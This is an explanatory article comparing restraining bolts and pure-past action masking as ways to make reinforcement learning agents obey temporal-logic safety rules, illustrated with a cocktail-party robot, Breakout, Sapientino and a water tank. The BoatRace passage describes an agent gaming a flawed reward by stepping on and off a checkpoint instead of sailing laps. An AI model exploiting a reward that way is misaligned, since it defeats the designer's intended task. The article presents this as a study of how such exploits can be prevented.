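# Restraining bolts and preemptive action masking: penalising unsafe actions or making them unavailable

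## Putting a safety rule in the reward or in the set of actions

Restraining bolts and preemptive action masks are two ways of making a reinforcement learning agent keep to a rule. In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. It will also try harmful actions, which can be disastrous in a car or a chemical plant. A restraining bolt adjusts the rewards so that the agent gets less reward for breaking the rule than for keeping it. A preemptive mask removes the forbidden action from the agent's options. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) brought the term "restraining bolt" into computer science in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, borrowing it from *Star Wars*, where owners fit the bolts to their droids.

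### The agent's task as a Markov decision process

Work on both methods uses the same example, a robot waiter at a cocktail party. In one version, the room is a five-by-five grid with four guests, two kinds of drink (coke and beer) and two kinds of snack (biscuits and chips). The robot can move, pick up an item and serve it, carrying one item at a time. It receives a reward for each completed delivery.

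Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, define it by these parts, along with a starting state:

- S, the states. A state here records where the robot is and where the items and the people are.
- Act, the actions: moving, picking up, serving.
- A(s), the availability function, which lists the actions on offer in state s.
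- Tr, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action.
- R, the reward function.
- γ, the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent does not know Tr or R at the start. It learns what its actions lead to and what rewards they bring by taking them.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action, and by definition that probability is zero for any action outside A(s). The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power k. In the party experiments γ is 0.999, so a delivery 100 steps away is worth about nine tenths of a delivery now.

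Many algorithms search for this policy through Q-values. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the standard method (Q-learning) moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find out that another was better. It therefore explores, which in the simplest scheme means choosing at random some of the time. The exploration rate in the party experiments was 0.2, or a random choice at about one step in five.

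### Changing R or changing A

Many descriptions of reinforcement learning leave out the availability function. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) note in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that researchers usually assume the same set of actions for every state, because varying sets complicate the notation and hinder fast computation on graphics processors. De Giacomo and colleagues follow that convention, so their MDP has no A(s). In a board game such as chess, A(s) is the list of legal moves in position s. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in that sense in *VAM*, where they train language models to choose moves.

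A restraining bolt changes R and leaves A alone. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus an extra reward r_i for every rule i that the history so far satisfies:

R′ = R + Σ r_i  and  A′ = A

A preemptive mask changes A and leaves R alone. Every action a has a condition φ_a, and the action stays on the list only while its condition is true:

R′ = R  and  A′(s) = A(s) ∩ {a : φ_a is true}

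In *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues compare penalising unsafe actions with making them unavailable, and conclude that a restraining bolt provides no safety guarantee because it only changes the reward.

In the Q-value formula, a bolt changes the reward r, while a mask changes which actions the maximum is taken over. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that an agent learning Q-values with a mask explores only among permitted actions, picks the best permitted action when it is not exploring, and ignores forbidden actions when it estimates the value of the next state.

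Suppose the robot is holding a beer beside a child. The nearest adult sits ten moves away, everyone keeps the same seat throughout training, and a delivery pays 1. Leaving later deliveries aside, serving the child has a Q-value of 1, and setting off for the adult has one of 0.999 to the power 10, or about 0.990. With no rule in force, the trained robot serves the child. If the designer subtracts 0.005 for the violation, serving the child is still worth 0.995 and the robot still does it, but if the designer subtracts 0.5, the robot goes to the adult. (The original bolt rewards compliance instead of penalising violations, but the robot makes the same kind of comparison.) With a mask, the designer doesn't have to choose a large enough penalty, because "serve" is missing from the list of actions and the robot takes the best of what remains.

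Readers cannot tell from the word "mask" alone which part of the MDP a design changes. In what Zhang and colleagues call verbalized action masking, they list the permitted chess moves in a language model's prompt, and any other answer brings a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. The model can still produce a forbidden move, so the method counts here as a penalty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite penalty is a soft constraint, and that the best policy gives forbidden moves zero probability only in the limit of an infinite penalty. In the masked MDP of Reboul and colleagues, the agent can also attempt a forbidden action, but it then receives no reward and moves to a dead state that it cannot leave.

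### What the robot cannot sense or remember

The rule at the party is one drink and one snack for each guest, and no alcohol for minors. The robot cannot follow this rule by itself because it cannot tell children from adults and has no memory of whom it has served. Trained only on the delivery reward, it learns to carry any item to any person by the shortest path.

A bolt or a mask can use its own sensors to detect what the robot cannot. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest a commercial face-recognition service for the guests' identity and age. These sensors output a set of fluents, which are true-or-false facts about the world, such as "the robot is at guest 3's seat", "the robot is holding alcohol" and "guest 3 is a minor". If a child takes guest 3's seat, where an adult sat the evening before, the robot's state stays the same, but "guest 3 is a minor" changes from false to true.

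The people who build a robot and the people responsible for the rule may be different, and separate sensors spare each group from having to rebuild the other's description of the world. Nobody has to specify how the guests' ages relate to the robot's coordinates, because both sets of readings come from the same room. One bolt can also serve several agents. De Giacomo and colleagues attached the same bolt to two players of the video game Breakout, one that could only slide its paddle and one that could also shoot, and both learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The drawback is that the bolt depends on the extra sensors. If the face-recognition service classifies a fifteen-year-old as an adult, the fluent is wrong, and neither the reward nor the list of actions will reflect the violation.

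Rules that depend on the past are a separate difficulty. The robot can apply the ban on alcohol for minors using present facts alone, but not "one drink per guest", because serving a guest a coke breaks that rule only if the guest has already had a drink. Such a rule is history-dependent, or non-Markovian. An ordinary MDP cannot express it, because its rewards and available actions depend only on the current state, and the usual learning algorithms rely on this.

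The remedy is to add the missing history to the state. With four guests, eight true-or-false entries are enough to record whether each guest has had food and whether each has had a drink. Bolts and masks both extend the state in a way much like this, and the enlarged task is called a product MDP. The agent has to receive this record too, because, as De Giacomo and colleagues point out, it could not otherwise act differently at different stages of the task.

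A rule about histories also needs a language that a computer can check. Both methods use temporal logic, which adds words about time to "and", "or" and "not". Restraining bolts use a version that looks forward along a finite history, LTLf (linear temporal logic on finite traces):

- "Always p" is true if p holds at every step from now to the end. "Always, no minor receives alcohol" is an example.
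- "Eventually p" is true if p holds now or at some later step, as in "eventually, guest 3 has a drink".

Varricchione and colleagues write their masks in a version that looks only at the present and the past, PPLTL (pure-past linear temporal logic):

- "Yesterday p" is true if p held one step ago.
- "p since q" is true if q held at some step, now or earlier, and p has held at every step after that. "The robot has carried no alcohol since it served guest 3" has this form.

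"Since" can also be used to define "sometime in the past", which the drinks rule requires. The robot may not serve guest 3 a drink if guest 3 received one sometime in the past.

"Exactly one drink" combines two requirements. "At most one" can be enforced by checking past servings before each new one, while "at least one" requires that a drink eventually be served. The mask that Varricchione and colleagues wrote for the party restricts only the action "serve", so it blocks a second drink but does nothing to bring about the first. The robot brings the first drink because it is rewarded for deliveries.

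### Whether the agent may, and whether it does

"The robot obeys the rule" can mean that it cannot break the rule, that it does not break it while learning, or that it does not break it after training. Each claim needs separate evidence.

The robot can serve the child whenever A(s), the set of actions available in state s, includes that action. A restraining bolt penalises the action but leaves it in the set, so the robot may still serve the child when it explores during training. Suppose it has six actions to choose from and rates serving the child as the worst. At an exploration rate of 0.2, it will still serve the child about once in thirty such moments, because it ignores the ratings when it chooses at random. Varricchione and colleagues ran the party ten times, with 4,000 episodes per run, and report a median of 164.5 violations for the robot with the restraining bolt.

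Once training ends and exploration stops, the agent takes the action with the highest learned value. A bolt can succeed at this stage, as in the first party experiment, which had two guests and where the robot reached a policy that satisfied the rule after about a minute of simulation. De Giacomo and colleagues nevertheless claim no guarantee during or after training, partly because a bolt may require something the robot cannot do. Krasowski and colleagues similarly write that an agent under soft constraints can be unsafe during training, especially early on, and usually settles into safer behaviour, but without any formal guarantee.

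A mask makes an action unavailable both during and after training, for as long as it stays in place. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) tested what agents do when the mask is removed after training. They trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, with a mask that hid units the agent could not command. On the largest map, removing the mask cut the average score from 40 to about 17, and the agents tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times per episode, in episodes of at most 200 steps. This happens because masking sets the update to the agent's score for a hidden action to zero, so training never directly lowers that score.

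By contrast, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 for each invalid choice reached the full score of 40 on the smallest map and hardly ever made an invalid choice, although those choices were still available. On the larger maps the penalised agents harvested almost nothing, so their low count of invalid choices there is not evidence of success.

### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

The strategy-game experiments concern invalid actions, whereas a safety rule concerns unsafe ones. An invalid action has no effect, as when the robot tries to serve with an empty gripper or a game character walks into a wall. An unsafe action succeeds and causes harm, as when the robot is rewarded for serving a beer that the child then drinks. Designers can use the same code to mask both kinds, but Varricchione and colleagues observe that they mask invalid actions to speed up learning and unsafe ones to prevent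 harm.

Removing an unsafe action can lower the highest reward the agent can reach, because the harmful route may be the one that earns the most, as it was for the robot with an adult ten moves away. This is usually not a concern with invalid actions, which would only have wasted a step.

Invalid actions are also much easier to list than unsafe ones. The rules of chess define exactly which moves are legal, but whether an action is safe depends on what happens next. Krasowski and colleagues therefore distinguish the actions that are safe from those that a checking method can verify as safe. The verified set may be smaller, in which case a mask that relies on it also blocks some safe actions. Experiments with invalid actions offer good evidence about how a mask affects learning, but little about whether anyone can correctly list the actions a safety rule should exclude.

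Reboul and colleagues consider it "fundamentally flawed" to teach an agent which actions are permissible by deducting reward. Permissibility is a fixed yes or no, but rewards are noisy, and a penalty mixes the two into a single number. In their setting, one attempt reveals for certain whether an action is valid, so the agent has no reason to repeat a known mistake. This is a strong argument against penalties when a failed attempt wastes only time or a calculation. It helps less with unsafe actions, because trying one to find out whether it is allowed is already a violation.

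## How a restraining bolt rewards compliance

The *Restraining Bolt* entry in the official *Star Wars* databank describes a small cylinder that restricts a droid's actions. A handheld "caller" used with the bolt makes the droid stop and report to its master. De Giacomo and colleagues borrowed the name for a bolt that only rewards compliance and doesn't restrict any actions.

Other researchers have used the name "restraining bolt" in a way closer to the films. In a 2023 talk, Natasha Alechina, one of Varricchione's co-authors, used it for an automaton that intercepts unsafe actions. This automaton is a mask, unlike the 2019 bolt, which generates rewards. She treated the use of logic to generate rewards as a separate topic.

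### A list of rules with a reward for each

A bolt is a list of pairs (φ_i, r_i), where φ_i is a rule written as a logical formula and r_i is the reward for satisfying it. The formulas refer only to the bolt's own fluents, which are not part of the agent's state.

After each step, the bolt sends the agent the extra reward and a record of how far each rule has progressed. It does not send the fluents, so the robot may learn that a rule is now broken without learning that guest 3 is a child.

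The bolt contains no model of the room or of how the robot learns. Its designer needs to know only the rough size of the agent's ordinary rewards, to scale the bolt's rewards suitably. De Giacomo and colleagues call the choice of scale important but do not address it in their paper.

### Two languages for rules

LTLf, the forward-looking temporal logic that bolts use, has two basic operators:

- "Next p" is true if there is a following step and p holds there.
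- "p until q" is true if q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that one.

The operators "eventually" and "always" are defined from these. "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never happens. Because the histories are finite, "next p" is false at the final step whatever p is. A weaker version, "if there is a next step, p holds there", is true at the final step. The formula "if there is a next step, something false holds there" is true only at the final step, so it can be used to mark the end of a history.

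A second language, LDLf (linear dynamic logic on finite traces), adds regular expressions, which describe patterns in a sequence using "followed by", "or" and "repeated any number of times". LDLf can express some rules that LTLf cannot, such as "the robot has served an even number of drinks".

In slides for a 2018 talk, De Giacomo and colleagues use LDLf to express the rule that a Breakout player must clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The pattern is any number of steps with no column cleared, then one or more steps with only the leftmost column cleared, and so on until every column is cleared.

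### The no-alcohol rule as an automaton

Software can translate any formula in either language into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states Q, a starting state, a set F of accepting states and a transition function δ. After each step, δ takes the current automaton state and the latest fluents and gives the next state. The automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula, so its current state holds all the information about the past needed to apply the rule.

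The ban on alcohol for minors needs two fluents, "the robot has just served alcohol" and "the person it served is a minor". The formula is "always, not both", and its automaton has two states:

- *Clean* is the starting state and is accepting. The automaton stays here until both fluents are true at the same step, and then moves to *broken*.
- *Broken* is not accepting, and no transition leads out of it.

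Suppose the bolt gives a reward of 0.1 at every step that ends in *clean*, and a delivery still gives a reward of 1. One evening might go as follows, with the moves between seats left out.

| Step | Robot's action | Alcohol just served? | Recipient a minor? | Automaton state | Delivery reward | Bolt's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up a beer | No | No | Clean | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Serves it to guest 1, an adult | Yes | No | Clean | 1 | 0.1 |
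| 3 | Picks up a beer | No | No | Clean | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Serves it to guest 3, a child | Yes | Yes | Broken | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Picks up a beer | No | No | Broken | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Serves it to guest 3 again | Yes | Yes | Broken | 1 | 0 |

At step 4 the robot still receives its delivery reward, but it loses the 0.1 reward at that step and every later one. With a thousand steps left, that loss would be large, but with five left it is only about 0.5, less than the delivery reward. A designer can make the loss depend less on timing by using a special fluent called *Done*, which becomes true when the episode ends. A formula that includes *Done* gives its reward only at the end, so the robot loses nearly the same amount whether it violates the rule early or late.

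The second beer for the child, at step 6, does not reduce the robot's reward, because the robot had already lost the bolt's reward for the rest of the evening. Later researchers built bolts that subtract reward for each violation, so repeat violations are also penalised. De Giacomo and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by ending the episode as soon as the agent could no longer satisfy any formula.

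### Rules that require an achievement

The robot can keep the no-alcohol rule by doing nothing, but "exactly one drink for guest 3" requires it to act. The automaton for that rule starts in the state *none* and has two other states, *one* and *too many*. *One* is the only accepting state, so the bolt gives no reward until the robot has brought guest 3 a drink, and it stops giving reward if the robot brings another.

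Masking "serve" could prevent the second drink but could not make the agent serve the first. With a restraining bolt, the designer can put both "serve everyone" and "never serve alcohol to a minor" in the same formula.

A single automaton for the full party rule needs 17 states if there are two guests. Sixteen of them record which of the four deliveries the robot has made, and the last covers every history in which the robot has already broken the rule. With four guests, the automaton needs 257 states.

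### How large the automaton can become

Tracking the automaton's state gives the agent more to learn. For the two-guest rule, a robot that learns a separate Q-value for every state and action needs a table up to 17 times as large, because the best action beside a guest depends on what the robot has already delivered.

De Giacomo and colleagues note that the number of states in the automaton may be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. In the worst case, a formula of size n needs on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, which is more than four billion when n = 5.

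De Giacomo (2021), in *Reactive Synthesis, Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Linear Temporal Logic*, breaks the translation into stages, two of which can each cause an exponential increase in size. One produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states. The other makes it deterministic by tracking the set of states the nondeterministic automaton might be in, and an automaton with k states has 2ᵏ such sets.

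De Giacomo adds that in practice the automaton is usually much smaller once software has merged the states that make no difference to the verdict. Rules that refer only to the past avoid one of the two exponential increases, so designers have good reason to phrase rules that way when they can.

Alternatively, the designer could devise the record of progress by hand. This is easy for a small party, but De Giacomo and colleagues consider it virtually impossible in all but very simple cases.

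### The enlarged task and Theorem 6

With the bolt attached, the agent chooses its action from its own state s and the current states of the m automata, q = (q_1, …, q_m). A prime marks the value after the step. The reward in this enlarged task, the product MDP, is

R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + Σ r_i, summed over every rule i for which q′_i is in F_i

The term R(s, a, s′) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The sum adds the bolt's reward for each rule whose automaton is in an accepting state after the step.

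De Giacomo and colleagues prove in Theorem 6, their main result, that ordinary reinforcement learning on this product MDP solves the original problem. An optimal policy for the product MDP corresponds to an optimal policy for the agent with the bolt attached. The designer can therefore use a standard algorithm and change only the reward and the features the agent sees.

This is surprising because the agent never sees the fluents on which part of its reward depends. The proof begins with a larger task whose states also include the fluents, written ℓ. In that task, the value of following a policy satisfies the Bellman equation, which equates the value of a state with the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

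v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) · [R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γ · v(q′, s′, ℓ′)]

The old fluents ℓ could affect the right-hand side through the reward or the probability P. The reward depends on the automaton states, not on ℓ. De Giacomo and colleagues remove ℓ from P because δ computes q′ from q and the new fluents ℓ′, without using ℓ. The value then no longer depends on ℓ, and summing over ℓ′ leaves the Bellman equation for the product MDP.

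The reason given for removing ℓ is incomplete. It covers q′, but the probabilities of s′ and ℓ′ may also depend on ℓ. Suppose a child takes guest 3's seat on half of the evenings and an adult takes it on the others. The robot's state is the same on both kinds of evening, and the automaton is in *clean*. Serving a beer at that seat always leads to *broken* if the child is there and never if the adult is, so the value of the situation depends on a hidden fluent. The robot can only act on the probabilities, treating the seat the same way every evening until its own state or the automaton's changes.

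The step is sound if q and s determine everything about ℓ that affects what happens next. This holds if every guest keeps the same seat throughout training, because the robot can then learn not to serve beer at seat 3 without knowing why. In the party experiment, people sat in known, predefined positions.

De Giacomo and colleagues also caution in the 2018 slides that the agent does not learn the same policy as it would if it could see the bolt's features. If the hidden fluents never affected what happens next, the agent could not earn more reward by seeing them.

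### Breakout, Sapientino and the cocktail party

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks. A simulator computed the result of each action, the bolt ran as a separate process with its own virtual sensors, and the agent learned from the combined reward. An episode ended when the agent satisfied the formula, could no longer satisfy it, or reached a maximum number of actions.

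The agents learned with n-step Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the value of the best next action. The n-step version adds up the next n rewards before it relies on an estimate. With n set to 100, a reward at the end of a long sequence quickly affects the choices that led to it. De Giacomo and colleagues used the same discount factor (0.999) and exploration rate (0.2) for all three tasks, and report that the trend of the results did not depend much on these settings.

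The bolt also used reward shaping, giving part of its reward early, as the automaton progressed, so that the agent did not have to complete the whole rule by chance before receiving any reward.

| Task | Agent | Rule in the bolt | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | Moves the paddle and fires | Clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | Moves the paddle only | Clear the columns from left to right | 1 hour |
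| Sapientino | Moves in four directions | Visit two cells of each colour, in order | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino | Drives forward and back, and turns | Visit all three cells of each colour, in order | 1 hour |
| Cocktail party, two guests | Moves, picks up and delivers | One drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |

In Breakout, the agent's state contained the position of the paddle and the position and direction of the ball, but nothing about the bricks. Its only information about which columns were gone came from the bolt's record. That record omitted the individual bricks left in a column, which affect where the ball goes next. The condition that the proof of Theorem 6 depends on therefore does not hold in this game. Both players still learned to follow the left-to-right order, but the theorem does not show that their policies are the best ones.

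Sapientino is an educational game in which children aged five to eight program a small robot to visit matching cells on a board. The simulated version had a five-by-seven grid with three cells in each of seven colours. The robot sensed only its position and direction, while the bolt sensed the colour of the current cell and whether the robot had just beeped to announce a visit. Without the bolt, the robot could learn to move about the board but not to match colours, so the bolt supplied the goal of the game rather than restraining an existing habit. With it, the robots reached the full score of 14 visits when the rule required two cells of each colour, and 21 when it required three.

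The Sapientino rule also shows how easy it is to write the wrong formula. De Giacomo and colleagues print a fragment of the rule for the first colour. One clause is meant to make the robot beep on a second cell after the first, but it requires only that, for at least one of the three cells, a beep there leads to a beep on another. If the robot never beeps on cell 2, the condition for cell 2 holds trivially, so a single beep on cell 1 satisfies the whole fragment. The score of 14 suggests that the bolt in the experiment did require pairs of beeps. If it had used the fragment as printed, the robot could have collected the reward with half as many beeps.

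At the party, the robot reached the full score of four, one for each delivery. De Giacomo and colleagues also attached a different bolt to the Sapientino agent and had it learn ten tasks in a version of Minecraft, a game of gathering and building. They report success but do not include the results.

These experiments show that agents in small simulated worlds can learn to comply from a bolt's reward. They are weaker evidence of how reliably agents do so, because De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that the agent would always find a compliant policy. They also scored the best policy found so far with exploration switched off, and did not count violations during training.

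*Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that derives the formula from recordings of an expert agent, so the designer no longer has to write it. The resulting bolt trains a second agent to imitate the expert, even if the two have different sensors and actions.

### When the bolt's sensors are uncertain

Theorem 6 also assumes that the automaton always moves to the correct state, which requires correct fluents. In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the perfect sensors with image classifiers that give a probability for each fluent. Their bolt treats a fluent as true if its probability is 0.5 or more, but subtracts a small penalty if the probability is 0.9 or less. The agent therefore earns the most by complying where the classifiers can detect it with high confidence.

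Verma and colleagues tested four rules on a six-by-six grid, including "stay on the edge" and "visit the top-right corner only once". They inspected the agent's behaviour and judged that it followed the rule in all eight combinations of rule and learning algorithm. One rule let the agent pass through either the top-right or the bottom-left corner. The classifier for the bottom-left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, and the agent went through the top-right corner. The rule favoured neither corner, so the preference came from the quality of the classifier.

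In Breakout, the rule was to clear the left column eventually, but the agent had not learned to play the game after 2.8 million frames. The small penalty also does not protect against a classifier that is wrong with a probability above 0.9.

### The best policy may still break the rule

Even with perfect sensors and unlimited training, Theorem 6 guarantees only the policy with the highest combined reward. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore "do not guarantee the hard satisfaction of constraints even after training". They explain that a bolt's designer may choose any features and any formula, including a formula the agent cannot satisfy.

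At the party this could happen if the bar had only beer left. The robot could not then bring every guest a drink without giving the child alcohol. Its behaviour would depend on how the designer had divided up the rule. If the ban on alcohol for minors has its own formula and reward, the robot can still earn that reward by leaving the child without a drink. If a single formula covers the whole rule, no history can satisfy it, and the bolt never gives its full reward. The robot is then left with its delivery reward and whatever reward the shaping provides, and it may well serve the child beer. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) claim in *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the agent conforms "as much as possible", but with a single formula the reward may not distinguish partial compliance from none.

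An agent might break a rule even when it could obey it. De Giacomo and colleagues overstate the case in their 2018 slides when they write that if the learned policy fails to satisfy the rule, no policy could have satisfied it. That is true only if the bolt's reward outweighs everything the agent could gain by breaking the rule. If the reward is too small, a policy that obeys the rule may exist but earn less than one that breaks it.

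A designer who wants certainty that the robot will obey has to check the finished policy. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest model checking, in which software examines every course that events could take under the policy. Someone must first describe how the agent's actions change the bolt's fluents, for example which seats hold children and what happens when the robot serves there. Training with a bolt doesn't require this description.

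## How a preemptive mask removes actions

A preemptive mask gives every action its own condition and offers the agent only the actions whose conditions are currently true. Varricchione and colleagues presented the design at a 2023 workshop as a "preemptive restraining bolt" and renamed it "pure-past action masking" for the 2024 AAAI conference. The new name is clearer because the mask adds no reward.

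A mask consists of a set of fluents and one formula φ_a for each action a. Before each choice, software checks these formulas against the history so far. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of a water-tank controller that may open a valve only if the valve is closed now and was closed one step ago.

The formulas can refer to the present and the past but not to the future, because the mask must produce its list before the agent acts. If an action is dangerous because of what might happen several steps later, the designer has to express that danger as a condition that the sensors can check now.

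### "Yesterday" and "since"

A formula in PPLTL, the past-looking logic these masks use, is either a single fluent or built from shorter formulas with "not", "and", "yesterday" or "since". "Yesterday φ" means that φ was true at the previous step, so it is false at the first step. "φ since ψ" means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true at every step after it. "Sometime in the past φ" is short for "true since φ", and "historically φ" means that φ has been true at every step so far.

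Varricchione and colleagues use "since" to fix a badly designed reward in BoatRace, a game on a five-by-five grid. A boat is supposed to sail clockwise around a track with checkpoints on its north, east, south and west sides. Each step gives a reward of −1, and arriving at a checkpoint in the clockwise direction adds 3. The boat can step back off a checkpoint and on again indefinitely, gaining 1 every two steps without completing a lap.

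The mask offers "move west" only while this formula is true:

(not (north or west)) since (south or east)

Each fluent is true at the step when the boat moves onto that checkpoint, so the formula is true when the last checkpoint reached was the southern or eastern one. The other three directions have matching formulas. A boat that has just reached the southern checkpoint can continue west, but it cannot turn back, because "move east" is allowed only if the last checkpoint reached was the northern or western one.

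Varricchione and colleagues trained a masked and an unmasked agent ten times each, for 200,000 steps per run. They scored each agent by its clockwise moves minus its anticlockwise moves, with a maximum of 100. The masked boat learned to sail laps as well as possible, while the unmasked boat scored 0 because it went back and forth over one checkpoint. Both had the same reward, so the mask corrected the behaviour without a change to the reward.

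### Updating a formula one step at a time

Varricchione and colleagues show that the current fluents and the truth value of each subformula one step ago are enough for the software to use before each choice. A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula. The software therefore doesn't need to reread the history each time, even when an episode lasts a thousand steps.

For "yesterday φ", the software looks up the stored value of φ. For "φ since ψ", it uses the following equivalence:

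φ since ψ = ψ is true now, or (φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true one step ago)

The table applies this rule to "move west" as the boat sails clockwise from the eastern checkpoint.

| Step | Checkpoint reached | South or east now? | North or west now? | Formula one step ago | Formula now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | Yes | No | False | True |
| 2 | None | No | No | True | True |
| 3 | South | Yes | No | True | True |
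| 4 | None | No | No | True | True |
| 5 | West | No | Yes | True | False |
| 6 | None | No | No | False | False |

At step 5 "move west" disappears from the list, and it returns when the boat next reaches the eastern checkpoint. The time for each update depends on the length of the formula, not the length of the history.

### The party rule, clause by clause

At the cocktail party, the mask restricts only the action "serve". The robot can always move and pick things up. "Serve" is on the list if, for at least one guest g, the robot is at g's seat and one of these conditions holds:

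- The robot is holding food, and g has not received food at any time in the past.
- The robot is holding a drink, g has not received a drink at any time in the past, and either g is not a minor or the drink is not alcoholic.

In symbols, with "once" for "sometime in the past", the formula is

φ_serve = ⋁_g [ at_g ∧ ( (holding_food ∧ ¬once served_food_g) ∨ (holding_drink ∧ ¬once served_drink_g ∧ (¬minor_g ∨ ¬holding_alcohol)) ) ]

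Suppose guest 3 is a child.

| Robot's situation | What guest 3 has had | Is "serve" offered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| At guest 3 with a beer | Nothing | No | Guest 3 is a minor and the drink is alcoholic |
| At guest 3 with a coke | Nothing | Yes | Every clause for drinks is true |
| At guest 3 with a coke | A coke | No | Guest 3 has already had a drink |
| At guest 3 with chips | A coke | Yes | Guest 3 has not had food |
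| At guest 3 with nothing | Nothing | No | The robot has nothing to serve |
| Between seats with a coke | Nothing | No | The robot is not at any guest's seat |

In the last two rows, "serve" would be invalid rather than unsafe, but the same formula removes it. The masked robot therefore has fewer useless actions to try than a robot with a restraining bolt, which gives it a learning advantage unrelated to safety.

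The formula also assumes a single robot. If two robots reached guest 3 at the same time, each with a coke, both could have "serve" on their lists and the guest would get two drinks. A thesis on this problem, *Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a central mask that permits or blocks combinations of actions. An algorithm then splits it into a separate mask for each agent, so the agents don't need to communicate while they act. The thesis includes a proof that the separate masks preserve the central mask's safety guarantee.

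### The best policy among those that obey

As with a bolt, the agent learns in a product MDP, which adds the rule's memory to the state. Each state is a pair (s, v), where s is the agent's own state and v is the set of subformulas that are true at that point. The actions and rewards are

A′(s, v) = A(s) ∩ {a : φ_a ∈ v}  and  R′ = R

After an action, the world produces a new state s′ and new fluents, and the update rule then gives exactly one new set v′.

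In Theorem 1, Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent can find an optimal policy for the masked task by learning an ordinary policy on this product MDP. They compare this agent with one that remembers the whole history. Both agents have the same available actions, because v determines which formulas are true. Their rewards and transition probabilities are also the same. Remembering more than v therefore brings no extra reward.

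This proof avoids the difficulty in the corresponding theorem for restraining bolts, where the agent does not see the fluents. Here, v includes every fluent that appears in a formula, because such a fluent is itself a subformula. If a child takes guest 3's seat, for example, v changes and the agent can respond at once. The proof still assumes that s and the fluents together determine the probabilities of what comes next.

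An agent trained this way never takes an action that its formulas forbid, during or after training, and it can still learn the best of the policies that obey them. Theorem 1 applies to the formulas as written, whether or not they match the designer's intention. A mask much stricter than necessary also satisfies the theorem, but it excludes safe policies that might have earned more reward.

The memory adds to what the agent must learn. With k subformulas, v can take at most 2ᵏ values, so the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the formulas. For k = 5 that is 32 values, while a bolt's automaton for a formula of size 5 has more than four billion states in the worst case. A neural network that takes each subformula as a separate input needs only k extra inputs. In practice many combinations never occur, because the truth of one subformula often determines the truth of another.

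### The hot water tank

The party rule concerns past servings, so it is easy to turn into a condition on "serve". A hot water tank is harder because the danger lies in the future. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre tank and tries to keep the heating cost low, without knowing beforehand how the cost depends on the water level. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second.

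The tank must never overflow or run dry, so the level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, because rapid switching wears it out. Varricchione and colleagues turn these rules into two formulas:

- φ_open: the level is at most 93 litres, and if the valve is closed now, it was also closed one and two seconds ago.
- φ_close: the level is at least 4 litres, and if the valve is open now, it was also open one and two seconds ago.

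The numbers 93 and 4 do not appear in the original rules. They come from calculating the worst that can happen before the agent may switch the valve back:

- After opening, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. If 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, the tank gains 6 litres. Starting from 93 it reaches 99, which is allowed, but starting from 94 it reaches 100.
- After closing, the valve has to stay closed for three seconds. If 1 litre flows out each second, the tank loses 3 litres. Starting from 4 it falls to 1, which is allowed, but starting from 3 it runs dry.

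Varricchione and colleagues did this calculation by hand. It is easy with one valve and fixed limits on the flow, but a designer would have to repeat it for every action in a larger system.

### When the mask leaves no action

The limits are right when the agent switches the valve, but the printed formulas fail one second later. The agent has only two actions, "open" and "close", so it keeps an open valve open by choosing "open" again, which Varricchione and colleagues say has no effect.

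Suppose the valve has been closed for a while and the agent opens it at exactly 93 litres. The table is based on the fastest possible rise.

| Seconds after opening | Level | Is "open" offered? | Is "close" offered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the moment of choice) | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 95 | No, the level is above 93 | No, the valve has just opened |
| 2 | 97 | No, the level is above 93 | No, the valve was still closed two seconds ago |
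| 3 | 99 | No, the level is above 93 | Yes |

For two seconds the agent has no permitted action. The same thing happens at the other end of the range, when the agent closes the valve at 4 litres and the level drops to 3.

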